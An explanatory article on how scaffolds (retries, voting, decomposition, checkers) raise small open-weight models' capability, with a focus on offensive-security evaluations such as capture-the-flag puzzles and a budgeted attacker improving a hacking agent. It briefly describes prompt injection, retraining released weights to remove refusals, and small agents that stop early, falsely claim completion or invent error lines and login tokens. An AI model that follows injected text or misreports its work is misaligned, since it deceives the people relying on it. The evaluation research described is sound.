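# Small language models with scaffolds: the capability they gain and the security risks that follow

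## What are small language models, agents and scaffolds?

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and its size usually means how many parameters it has. A small language model can run on a single workstation or consumer device. Today that usually means it has fewer than about 40 billion parameters, while the largest models have more than a trillion.

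By itself, a language model only produces text. To use it for tasks such as answering customers or breaking into a computer, someone has to write software that gives it instructions, carries out the actions it specifies and returns the results. This software is called a scaffold, or harness. An agent is a language model running in a loop inside a scaffold, where it chooses an action, receives the result and then chooses the next one.

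A small model in a good scaffold can do work that it fails at alone, and users can run it on their own computers. This changes the old security assumption that hacking with AI requires a large proprietary model. Early studies found that only the largest proprietary models could manage multi-step hacking tasks. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (Nordio and Lotto, 2026) describes the cost of those models and their owners' control over access as a natural safeguard.

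### How small is small?

The size at which a language model counts as small has risen over time. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presented GPT-2 as a large model. It was large for its time, with 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. Nordio and Lotto observe that by 2026 it is smaller than many models called small. Models have also become more capable for their size. In an early sign of this, which *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026) cites, LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with about a tenth of its parameters.

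*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by researchers at the chip company NVIDIA, therefore defines a small model as one that fits on common consumer electronics and responds fast enough to serve one user's agent. The paper sets the upper limit for 2025 at roughly 10 billion parameters. Wang (2026) uses the same figure in *Rethinking Scale*, but Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test "small" models of 8 to 30 billion parameters in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*.

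Memory mostly settles whether a device can run a model. A computer stores each parameter with a certain number of bits, and there are 8 bits in a byte, so:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 27 billion parameters at 16 bits each needs 27 × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 GB of memory, more than consumer graphics cards usually have. At 4 bits it needs 13.5 GB, which a good gaming card can hold. This reduction in precision, called quantization, usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

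| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion (GPT-2) | 3 GB | 0.75 GB |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB |
| 117 billion | 234 GB | 58.5 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB |

These figures cover only the parameters. A running model also needs memory for its context, the text it can take into account at one moment, and a longer context needs more memory. For gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI released for download in August 2025, *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025) reports 41.8 GB in use before any input, which matches the formula's result for 20.9 billion parameters at 16 bits. It also reports a peak of about 43.5 GB with a context of 2,048 tokens, which is short for a model that accepts up to 131,072.

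According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the published version of gpt-oss-20b stores most of its parameters at 4.25 bits each and runs on systems with 16 GB of memory.

The same model's size takes two numbers to describe, because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains 32 blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router picks four of them for each token. Only 3.6 billion parameters, called the active parameters, are used to produce any given token. The other 17 billion still have to sit in memory, because the router may pick them for the next token. Memory use therefore depends on total parameters, while the amount of arithmetic per token, and hence speed, depends on active parameters.

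The number of active parameters is only a rough guide to a model's speed. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025) reports 178 tokens a second for gpt-oss-20b and 128 for gpt-oss-120b. That ratio of 1.4 is about the ratio of their active parameters (3.6 against 5.1 billion), although the larger model has more than five times as many parameters in total. But *GPT-OSS-20B* found gpt-oss-20b only 32% faster than Qwen3-32B, which uses all of its roughly 32 billion parameters for every token. The serving software evidently has a considerable effect on speed too.

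### Small, cheap and open-weight

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, whatever its size. A model can be small, cheap or open-weight without being all three, but writers often treat these as one property. Yang and colleagues, for instance, use "small language models" for models that are cheaper, smaller and open-weight, which is reasonable for a study of business costs.

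The larger of OpenAI's two models, gpt-oss-120b, is open-weight but not small. It has 116.8 billion parameters and, even after quantization, needs a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. Only 5.1 billion of those parameters are active for each token, so running it takes less computation per token than running an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model. The biggest open-weight models have more than a trillion parameters, far too many for any consumer device to hold.

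GPT-2, by contrast, was small by today's standards but not open at its launch. OpenAI withheld the full model over fears of misuse and released a much smaller version instead. Today, a company similarly withholds a small model when it offers access only through its own servers.

A smaller model can use more energy per completed task than a larger one. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (Siraj and Barbati, 2026) measured this energy use for 15 open-weight models on two synthetic agent tasks. At 100 steps, a 1.7-billion-parameter model used almost four times as much energy per completed task as an 8-billion-parameter one, because one bad step can make a whole attempt fail and failed attempts still use energy.

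Whether a model is open-weight, small or cheap matters for security. Once a model's weights are released, determined attackers can retrain it to get past its refusals, and the developer can't add protections or revoke access, as OpenAI acknowledges of its own open-weight release. The model's size determines what hardware those attackers need. Price affects how many attempts attackers can afford. A cheap hosted model gives them many attempts, but the provider can monitor them and cut them off.

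### One turn of an agent loop

OpenAI's model card includes an example in which a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The scaffold first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a description of one available tool (a function that returns the current weather for a named place) and the user's question.

The model outputs a short note that it needs the weather function and a tool call, which is structured text that names the function and fills in the location. The scaffold reads the tool call, runs the function and adds the result to the context. It then completes one turn by calling the model again with the longer context, and the model either answers the user or requests another action.

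The printed example contains a mistake. The prompt describes a tool named `get_current_weather`, but the model calls `get_weather`. This is probably a documentation error, but a strict scaffold would reject such a call and add an error message to the context, so the model could correct the name on its next turn. Much of what scaffolds do for small models is similarly simple.

A customer-service agent of the kind Siraj and Barbati describe repeats the same loop to read a booking record, check a policy, call a payment system and send a confirmation. If the scaffold's builder replaces the weather function with a command line, the loop stays the same, but the agent can do nearly anything a program on that machine can do. What an agent can do therefore depends on its tools and permissions at least as much as on its model. Because the loop puts tool results into the same context as the instructions,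 an outsider can make the agent follow their orders by placing text on a web page or in an email that it reads. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

Scaffolds differ in how much they leave to the model. The NVIDIA researchers distinguish agents in which the model directs the tool calls from systems in which ordinary code controls the sequence and calls a model only for particular pieces. Many real systems fall between the two, which makes it hard to tell whether the model or the code produced a success. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in which an 8-billion-parameter model directed attacks on a deliberately vulnerable machine in an isolated laboratory. The controller software first ranked the possible targets, and it checked every command before running it. The paper distinguishes the model's own reasoning from the performance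 of the whole agent.

### Scaffold gain, human uplift and retraining

Scaffold gain is the rise in a fixed model's success rate when someone puts a better scaffold around it. Yang and colleagues report that Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open-weight model of about 26 billion parameters, had a 75.0% success rate on a budget-approval task in a general-purpose scaffold. Using a scaffold adapted to the task, without changing the model's parameters, raised the rate to 98.3%, slightly above the 97.3% achieved by Gemini 3.1 Pro, a frontier model.

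Adding a tool can improve or worsen a model's performance. In OpenAI's tests, tools raised gpt-oss-20b's score on HLE, a very hard general exam, from 10.9% to 17.3% at its highest reasoning setting. At its lowest setting, access to a terminal lowered its competitive-programming rating from 1366 to 1251.

Retraining changes a model's parameters. To imitate a capable attacker, OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b further on security puzzles and tested the altered model separately. Small models are easier to retrain, and the NVIDIA researchers estimate that adapting one takes a few GPU-hours. Researchers can also give a retrained model a better scaffold, but if they make both changes at once, they cannot tell which one produced the improvement.

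Human uplift is the increase in what a person can achieve when given an AI system. Measuring it requires comparing people who work with the system to people who work without it. The budget result above shows only what the agent did. Separate experiments would be needed to measure how much faster or better an accounts clerk would work with the agent, or to test whether a novice with a hacking agent could do damage that was previously beyond them.

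### How researchers measure hacking ability

Most of the evidence on offensive skill comes from two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag exercise, a puzzle in which a deliberately vulnerable system hides a string of text called the flag. Recovering the flag proves success and usually requires an exploit, which is a working method of using a software flaw to gain unauthorised access or control.

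OpenAI gave the model a Linux machine with standard security tools and ran each of more than 100 public exercises 16 times. It reports the chance that at least one of twelve attempts succeeds. The number of attempts matters when comparing scaffolds, because an elaborate scaffold often amounts to several attempts counted as one. The fair comparison is a best-of-k baseline, in which the plain agent tries a task k times and any success counts.

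These exercises are repeatable and easy to grade, but they are simplified. The solver knows a flaw exists because someone planted it, and nobody is defending the machine. Solutions to public puzzles also tend to circulate online, and OpenAI had to block websites that carried them.

A cyber range is closer to a real intrusion. It is a simulated network on which the agent must form a plan, find several weaknesses and chain them together. OpenAI built five scenarios and ran them with three levels of help: the goal alone, a rough plan, or part of the solution code. In August 2025, no model it tested solved any scenario with the goal alone or with the plan. Because every model scored zero at those two levels, the scores cannot be used to rank the models or to see how far each one got.

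Even a good range simplifies real conditions. You and colleagues report that their isolated laboratory could not test, among other things, whether an agent would evade detection or could keep its access over time. None of OpenAI's five scenarios involved operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as pumps, turbines and breakers.

Test scores can also understate what a model can do. OpenAI says its capture-the-flag scores are probably lower bounds, because better scaffolding could raise them substantially. A score measures the model and scaffold together, so a low score may reflect a poor scaffold.

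### Why organisations choose small agents

Cost is the clearest reason to use a small model. In the budget-approval task, Yang and colleagues paid $0.22 per query for the frontier model and about 8% of that for the small one in its adapted scaffold. They and Wang also mention delay and privacy. A model on the firm's own hardware doesn't need to send customer records to anyone, and it can work without an internet connection.

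*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* argues from these advantages that agents should use small models by default and a large one for the hard parts. An agent breaks a large job into subtasks, most of them narrow and repetitive, such as reading a command or filling in a template. The surrounding code needs output in one strict format and doesn't use the model's broader abilities. Small models can already do such work, the researchers argue, and serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, reaches the same conclusion.

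The NVIDIA researchers consider two serious objections. The first is that a large model understands language better than a small one of the same generation, and that this may show even on narrow tasks. They reply that a developer can retrain the small model for its task, and that a well-designed agent makes each subtask simple enough that the difference doesn't matter. The second objection is that a central provider keeps its machines busy and spreads its fixed costs, which may cancel the savings from using a smaller model. They concede that this question is open.

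They estimate that small models could replace large ones for 60% of queries in MetaGPT, 40% in Open Operator and 70% in Cradle, all open-source agents. These figures are judgements from reading how the agents use their models; they did not swap the models and run the agents. The estimates also assume small models specialised for the work.

Later experiments support a narrower version of the claim. Wang compared open models under 10 billion parameters working alone, as a single agent with tools, and in teams of agents. The single agent gave the best balance of performance and cost, while teams added overhead for little gain. Siraj and Barbati found that on 20-step tasks, a model with 3 billion parameters used a tenth as much energy per completed task as one with 27 billion. They found the reverse at 100 steps, though with a different pair of models, which suggests that the NVIDIA argument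 holds best for short jobs.

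## How does a scaffold make a small model more capable?

Small models often handle individual steps well but still fail long tasks, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. A scaffold helps mostly by making individual steps more reliable or by preventing a bad step from spoiling later ones.

### How small errors add up

In the simplest account, one bad step ruins the whole task. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ. A model that gets 95% of its steps right therefore completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the number of steps that a model can complete with a chosen success rate s:

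number of steps = ln s ÷ ln p

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time can complete a task of about 13.5 steps with an even chance of success (s = 0.5). At 99% accuracy the task can be about 69 steps long, and at 99.9% about 693. Going from 95% to 99% removes four-fifths of the errors and makes the feasible task about five times longer, so a small improvement in per-step accuracy can have a large effect on a long task.

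The simplest fix is to check each step and retry any that fail. If the scaffold detects every failure and allows one retry, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The success rate per step rises to 99.75%, and the same model completes the 20-step task 95% of the time. If the scaffold detects only half the failures, the success rate per step is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.95, or about 97.4%, and the model completes the task 59% of the time.

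| What happens to a failed step | Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| Checker catches half the failures, one retry | 97.4% | 59% | 7% |
| Checker catches every failure, one retry | 99.75% | 95% | 78% |

These figures assume that the checker never rejects correct work and that the second attempt is independent of the first. The second assumption is doubtful, since a model that misreads an instruction will often misread it again. If half the failures come from mistakes that the model always repeats, a perfect checker raises the success rate on the 20-step task from 36% to only 59%. If all the failures come from such mistakes, the rate stays at 36%.

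Sinha and colleagues tested open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on a task with many steps. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two 4-billion-parameter models got the first turn right almost every time, but by turn 15 even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs.

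Per-turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. Models did worse at turn 100 when the record contained more wrong answers, even models with more than 200 billion parameters. This is probably because a language model produces a plausible continuation of its context, and another mistake is plausible after a run of mistakes. Failures are therefore not independent, and pⁿ overestimates the success rate when p is the first-turn accuracy. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on versions of Qwen3 that write out their reasoning before they answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

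### Smaller pieces and shorter contexts

Decomposition means splitting a task into subtasks and giving each one to a separate model call. Each call has less to get wrong, and the scaffold can start it with a fresh context that holds only what the subtask needs. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the latest turns in Gemma 3 12B's context, its running total stayed correct for longer, and keeping fewer turns helped more. The earlier turns could be dropped because the running total already contained everything that mattered from them. Nordio and Lotto's context segmentation applies a similar idea to security puzzles.

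Very small models are bad at dividing a task into subtasks. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a scaffold for open-weight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on consumer hardware. The scaffold can hand subtasks to separate model calls, but only after the model has written a plan with at least four outstanding items. When asked for six independent summaries, a 2-billion-parameter model wrote a short, generic plan instead of one item per document, so the scaffold never made the separate calls. For models of this size, the person who builds the scaffold probably has to divide the task.

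Most tasks also depend on facts from earlier steps, so a scaffold that clears the context needs external memory, such as a file, a database or a summary. In *Three Roles, One Model*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, without such memory on one 24 GB graphics card. They tested it in AppWorld, a benchmark of realistic jobs across nine connected applications. The model often called an application's functions without reading the documentation and guessed at the parameters. The failed guesses filled its context until it lost the login tokens it had already obtained, and it used more turns getting them again.

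Their scaffold runs the same model in three roles:

- The main agent chooses the next action and writes the code for it.
- The summariser shortens the middle of a long history but has to copy login tokens and earlier results word for word.
- The corrector revises the agent's code. It receives only that code, the relevant documentation and the latest result if the last step failed, so mistakes elsewhere in the history can't influence it.

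With this scaffold, the model completed 8.9% of the 168 tasks, up from 5.4%, or about 15 tasks instead of 9. A 4-bit version improved from 3.0% to 5.9%. The statistical uncertainty is large with so few successes, but the changes in the 4-bit version's failures are consistent with the scaffold's design. Failures from wrong parameters fell from 29 to 15. Planning failures rose from 43 to 54, probably because more runs got far enough for a bad plan to stop them.

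On the hardest tasks, clearing the context sometimes removed a token or user ID that the corrector needed from earlier in the run, and the corrector could make one up. The full-precision model completed none of those tasks with or without the scaffold.

Wang and Huang found a similar problem when their scaffold shortened command output. It kept only the last 2,500 characters, on the assumption that errors and summaries come at the end. In one test, the three error lines that mattered were about 4,600 characters from the end. The average score fell from 1.00 to 0.35, and the model reported three plausible error lines that were not in the log. The model had instructions for saving the full output to a file and searching it, but followed them inconsistently. Wang and Huang conclude that the scaffold should save long output to a file automatically.

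### Tools and strict formats

Tools such as a calculator, a search function or a Python interpreter let a small model replace its unreliable recall and arithmetic with operations that ordinary software does well. For example, a few lines of code would keep Sinha and colleagues' running total without error. In one of Wang and Huang's tests, a 2-billion-parameter model was given a 250 KB file, much larger than its context could comfortably hold. It wrote and ran a short script instead of reading the file repeatedly.

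The model still has to choose a tool and fill in its inputs correctly. Scaffolds help by requiring typed outputs, which have fixed fields that each accept one kind of value, such as a whole number or an option from a list. If an answer doesn't fit, the scaffold can reject it, as with the misnamed weather function. Some serving software prevents the model from producing text that would break the format, though a correctly formatted answer can still be wrong.

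A scaffold also helps by giving the model fewer actions to choose from. Incalmo, a scaffold for network attacks, has the model choose high-level actions and leaves the individual commands to ordinary code.

With command validation, the scaffold checks each command before running it and might reject one that deletes files irreversibly or reaches outside the working directory. This protects the user's machine and can keep one mistake from ending the task, but a bad rule makes the agent perform worse. Wang and Huang's scaffold at first refused any Python code that contained the word "format", which can erase a disk in a command shell but is a routine text function in Python. The rule prevented the model from running its scripts, and the average score in the affected test was 0.167 until they fixed the rule.

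Small models also tend to write Unix commands on Windows machines. A short note about the operating system cut invalid commands from 1.00 to 0.33 per run. The note did not detectably change the final scores, because the model could usually recover after the first error message. Scaffold features can therefore save time without making the model more likely to succeed.

### Checks, retries and false claims of success

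A retry only helps if something detects the failure, and small models are poor at detecting their own failures. Wang and Huang ran a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 in three other open-source scaffolds, for a total of 54 runs. In 53 of them, the agent stopped within two minutes, although it had at least 90, and 31 runs earned no credit. Because the agent stopped so early, these runs look more like abandoned tasks than problems that were too hard.

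Mingbird checks the files before it lets the agent finish. It prevents the agent from finishing without doing any work, runs the task's tests if there are any, compares the agent's summary with the files that exist, and looks for unfinished items in the plan. When a check fails, it sends the model instructions for the next step.

To measure the value of these checks, Wang and Huang switched most of them off and ran 18 new tasks three times each. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.86 with all the checks and 0.71 when the scaffold only showed the model the task description again. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.06 to 0.25. Wang and Huang wrote both the scaffold and the tasks, so an independent test might well find a smaller effect.

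A simpler alternative would be to tell the model to check its own work. Wang and Huang instructed the model, in Mingbird and the three other scaffolds, to re-read the task, verify every required file and continue if anything was missing. This did not close the gap between the scaffolds.

Sinha and colleagues found something similar when they told models to recheck the running total at every turn. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the rechecking used up their context and they then collapsed sooner. Qwen3 models that reason before answering gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking. Running a test gives the model new information, which another round of its own reasoning may not do.

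Retries also need a stopping rule, because a small model may make the same call dozens of times. Mingbird compares each tool call with the previous ones. After five calls in a row to the same tool, it sends a warning, and if the agent keeps using identical inputs, it can disable the tool for the rest of the task. In the two tests of this feature, it interrupted repeated calls and the model recovered, but the average score stayed at 0.67.

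### Separating the plan from its execution

Planning is deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution is carrying them out. The planning failures that remained in McClendon and colleagues' experiment suggest that a model good at one may be bad at the other. A scaffold can take its plan from a person, a larger model or ordinary code, store it outside the small model's context, and give the model one step at a time. The mix of small and large models that the NVIDIA researchers proposed can work this way.

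If an agent completes a task from a plan that someone else wrote, we learn that its model can follow the plan, but not whether it could have come up with the plan itself.

### Voting

Voting can reduce errors even when there is no checker. The scaffold asks the model the same question several times and goes with the most common answer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, use a rule under which an answer wins once it has k more votes than any other. Suppose that the model gives the right answer with probability p, that it gives one particular wrong answer the rest of the time, and that votes are independent. The right answer then wins with probability:

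1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

For p = 0.95 and k = 3, this comes to 99.985%. The 20-step task succeeds 99.7% of the time and the 100-step task 98.6% of the time, using a little over three model calls per step. Both rates are higher than those of the perfect checker with one retry. The calculation assumes there is only one possible wrong answer, which is the worst case, since several different wrong answers would split the opposing votes.

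Voting favors the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. With k = 3, voting raises accuracy on a step from 60% to 77%, but if accuracy starts at 40%, it falls to 23%. Like retrying, voting doesn't help when the model keeps making the same mistake. If the model misreads the question the same way each time, the votes will agree on the wrong answer.

### A million steps without an error

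Meyerson and colleagues tested the limits of decomposition and voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that tried to write out the whole solution did well only up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves).

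MAKER uses a separate agent for every move. Each agent receives only the rules, a strategy for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns one move and the resulting position, which the scaffold passes to the next agent after a vote.

The researchers estimated each model's error rate on a sample of moves and projected the cost of the full puzzle. Relatively small models that don't reason at length had error rates comparable to those of more advanced reasoning models. gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, had the lowest projected cost, but the researchers chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini for the full run because its hosted service was more reliable. That model is cheap, but it is not open-weight and OpenAI has not published its size. The experiment therefore shows that the method works with a cheap hosted model, but its success with a small downloadable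 model is only projected.

With k = 3, MAKER solved the puzzle without an error. Without voting, a model that makes one error per thousand moves, roughly the rate measured for short responses, has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. According to the formula, voting raises that chance to about 35% with k = 2 and about 99.9% with k = 3. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

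Voting depends on splitting the task into small steps. When an agent makes many moves at once, two correct answers count as the same vote only if they match on every move, which becomes unlikely. For a model that gets 99% of moves right and needs a 95% chance of completing a million moves, giving each agent 100 moves instead of one roughly doubles the expected cost, according to the researchers' formula. Giving each agent 1,000 moves multiplies it by more than ten thousand.

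Correlated errors nearly caused trouble on one move, number 10,241, which needed 18 rounds of voting. In the two wrong answers the paper prints for that move, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end and so chose the same illegal move. It wrote the resulting position differently in each answer, so the two counted as different candidates and split the vote.

To reduce such errors, MAKER discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and asks the model again. When the researchers instead repaired badly formatted answers and kept overlong ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves, because a badly formatted answer is often a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong too.

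By contrast, Sinha and colleagues found only a marginal gain when Gemma 3 12B voted on the running total. One likely reason is that all the votes at a given turn shared the same long history, including any mistakes in it, while each of MAKER's votes started from a short context with a position that had already won a vote. If so, voting depends on fresh contexts as much as on extra calls.

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well:

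- The strategy is known in advance and fits in a few lines.
- Every step has one correct answer, and the scaffold can compare votes by exact match.
- The position of the disks contains everything that the next agent needs.
- Nothing is hidden, and nothing changes unless an agent moves a disk.
- The correct answers are known, so the researchers could measure the error rate beforehand.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can also solve the puzzle. They chose the puzzle to study execution over many steps, and they supplied the strategy so that the result would not depend on whether the models could find one. In a smaller experiment, they let agents built on gpt-4.1-mini break multiplication problems into parts themselves and vote on how to do it. The agents were perfect on five-digit numbers and about 95% accurate on six-digit numbers. This is some evidence that models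 can also decompose problems, though multiplication is still a task with exact answers.

### Where the knowledge sits

When researchers used gpt-4.1-mini to solve a million-step puzzle, they supplied the strategy, the division into steps, the voting rule and the signs of a bad answer, while the model supplied single moves. A scaffold often contains expertise that its model lacks, and it is then misleading to credit the result to the model alone rather than to the whole system.

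Wang and Huang describe the expertise that small models lack as mostly procedural. A small model has learned what a literature review looks like, but it doesn't reliably check that the file it was supposed to write exists. They put this procedural knowledge into Mingbird's code, where any compatible model can use it.

A scaffold can also supply knowledge of the subject. *CTIFoundry* (2026) adds specialised tools and written guidance for each kind of task to a standard scaffold for analysing cyber threats. With gpt-5.4, which is neither small nor open-weight, the average score was 0.829 with both additions and 0.746 without the guidance. The guidance raised the score on one task from 0.60 to 1.00 but lowered it on another from 0.787 to 0.723. The paper also reports that smaller models often failed to follow the guidance when it was in the system prompt (the general instructions at the start),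 but followed the same text reliably when it was in the user's message.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, finds that a scaffold's complexity doesn't predict how well it works, and that a few well-chosen operations can do nearly as well as a full set of features. It reports success rates from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large hosted model, in different software-engineering scaffolds.

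Components can also interfere with each other. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) examines this by trying all 32 combinations of planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-evaluation. Testing each component alone would miss this interference.

### What a scaffold cannot supply

A scaffold that retries or votes can only select from the answers its model produces. If the right answer comes up in one attempt out of 100, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of including it at least once. If the model never produces the right answer, more attempts won't help. Better tools or written guidance may let the model produce it, but then the scaffold's builder has supplied what the model lacked.

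The scaffold also has to recognise the right answer when it appears. A vote would reject an answer that comes up once in 100 attempts, so a rare success is useful only with an independent check. Some tasks come with a good check, such as a program's tests or a capture-the-flag exercise that accepts only the correct string. Other goals have no such test. For example, an intruder can easily confirm that a password works but may have no way to confirm that nobody has noticed the login.

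Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems cannot be divided into steps simple enough for a model to get right most of the time. Their method carries out the steps once they have been identified, but identifying them may be the hardest part of an unfamiliar task.

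## How large is the gain on measured tasks, and when does it disappear?

A fair test of whether a scaffold helps by organising the work better, rather than by giving the model extra tries, runs the same model on the same tasks with and without the scaffold. It also gives the plain agent as many tokens or attempts as the scaffold uses and scores it by best-of-k, which counts a task as solved if any of the k attempts is correct. On tasks without a reliable check, this score makes the plain agent look better than it would be in use, because someone would still have to pick the right answer from the k candidates.

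The tasks should also be ones the builder did not use to develop the scaffold. A scaffold adjusted until it passes one set of tasks may not do as well on others.

### An Explorer and a Worker on security puzzles

Nordio and Lotto ran a comparison of this kind with two small open-weight models, Gemma 4 E2B and E4B. They quantized both to 4 bits so each ran in under 6 GB of memory, and ran them on two AMD gaming cards. The puzzles came from picoCTF, a teaching competition, and ranged from searching a file system to solving problems at the level of a junior security professional.

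The method, context segmentation, uses one model in two roles. The Explorer proposes a course of action in ordinary language but never interacts with the target itself. It passes the proposal to a Worker, which has a command line and starts with an empty context. When the Worker finishes or fails, it writes a summary, and the Explorer either proposes another action or stops. The Explorer's context therefore fills with short summaries instead of pages of command output.

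The Explorer did worse than a plain agent on very simple puzzles because it overcomplicated them. Nordio and Lotto therefore ran a plain agent first and started the Explorer only if that agent gave up.

| Setup | E2B success | E2B tokens per task | E4B success | E4B tokens per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One plain attempt (average) | 0.14 | 2,363 | 0.23 | 2,695 |
| Best of 2 | 0.20 | 4,799 | 0.31 | 5,262 |
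| Best of 3 | 0.22 | 7,136 | 0.35 | 7,941 |
| Best of 4 | 0.23 | 9,400 | 0.38 | 10,875 |
| Best of 5 | 0.25 | 11,815 | 0.41 | 13,473 |
| Plain, then Explorer | 0.19 | 8,031 | 0.39 | 8,653 |

For E4B, success rose from 0.23 to 0.39. Five plain attempts scored slightly higher, at 0.41, but used 56% more tokens. Best-of-3, the closest match in tokens, scored 0.35, so retries alone would have produced about 0.12 of the 0.16 rise. The remaining 0.04 is no larger than the variation between the three Explorer runs, which scored 0.36, 0.40 and 0.41.

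Even 0.04 may overstate the Explorer's advantage. The token counts for best-of-k include every attempt, even those made after the agent had solved the puzzle, whereas the Explorer setup stops at its first success. If the plain agent also stopped there, best-of-4 would use roughly 8,300 tokens per task and best-of-5 about 9,900, assuming that failed attempts use as many tokens as successful ones. The two methods would then be about equal. If failed attempts are longer, as seems likely, the Explorer keeps some of its advantage.

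For E2B, plain retries (best-of-3) solved more puzzles with fewer tokens. Nordio and Lotto conclude that the Explorer needs a model that can solve the puzzle once given the right direction. Several other small models, including 4-bit versions of Qwen 3.5 with 4 and 9 billion parameters, never reached the final test because they kept reasoning until they filled their context.

In the paper's results table, tasks that the plain agent failed and the Explorer setup solved make up 18.52% of all tasks. The abstract describes the same figure as a share of the tasks that standard execution fails to complete. The plain agent failed 76.96% of all tasks, so the Explorer setup recovered about 24% of those failures. These were failures of single attempts, since the plain agent's successes in the table add up to 23%, its average for one try. The figure is therefore not evidence that the Explorer solves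 puzzles that repeated plain attempts would miss.

### Three roles on one graphics card

McClendon and colleagues found that a scaffold raised Qwen3-8B's score on AppWorld from 5.4% to 8.9%, and the 4-bit version's from 3.0% to 5.9%, but they didn't compare the scaffold with a plain agent given equal compute. The scaffold calls the model up to three times per step, and the plain agent got no extra attempts.

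At full precision, all six additional successes were on the easiest of the three difficulty levels, where the success rate rose from 15.8% to 26.3%. The middle level stayed at zero. Adding only the corrector to the 4-bit version raised its success rate from 3.0% to 4.8%, so the corrector accounted for three of the five extra successes and the summariser for the other two.

The 95% confidence intervals at full precision, 2.8% to 9.9% without the scaffold and 5.5% to 14.2% with it, overlap considerably. This doesn't rule out a real gain, particularly as both versions attempted the same tasks. The interval with the scaffold also includes the 7.1% scored by DeepSeek-Coder 33B Instruct, an open-weight model with four times as many parameters. McClendon and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the scaffolded model and DeepSeek-Coder is not statistically significant. GPT-4o, a large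 hosted model, scored 48.8%.

McClendon and colleagues also cite a separate study that suggests how much retries might have achieved. In that study, a plain Qwen3-8B completed 14.97% of these tasks per attempt on average, and 32.85% in at least one of four attempts. They attribute the difference from their own 5.4% to the use of several trials. That can explain the 32.85% but not the 14.97%, because an average over four attempts is still a single-attempt rate. Something else in the setup must differ, such as the basic instructions, the context length or the randomness in the model's output, and this difference apparently matters more than the three roles do.

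### What an attacker can buy with eight GPU-hours

An attacker doesn't care whether an improvement comes from organisation or from retries. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, therefore fixed the budget and asked how far an attacker could improve an agent within it. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, which is open-weight and small by parameter count, though the researchers ran it on data-centre graphics processors. The budget was eight hours on one H100 processor, which costs less than $36 to rent. The imagined attacker had no stronger model and no outside help, and could vary five things:

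- the number of attempts
- the number of rounds of interaction within each attempt
- the task instructions, which the model revises after each failure
- the model's parameters, through further training on its own successful attempts
- the agent's workflow, which the model redesigns between tests

On 36 picoCTF puzzles set aside for testing, the original agent succeeded in 58% of single attempts. The best use of the budget improved on this by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%. Much of that gain comes from comparing many attempts with one, so it isn't strictly a scaffold gain.

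In the study's one equal-compute comparison, however, the model solved more puzzles with a scaffold that revised its instructions between attempts. Eight GPU-hours allowed either 33 plain attempts or 15 with revised instructions. Each revision needed only one extra model call, in which the model read its last failed attempt and suggested what to avoid and what to try. The test is small, but it shows that an addition requiring little compute can beat plain retries with a 32-billion-parameter model.

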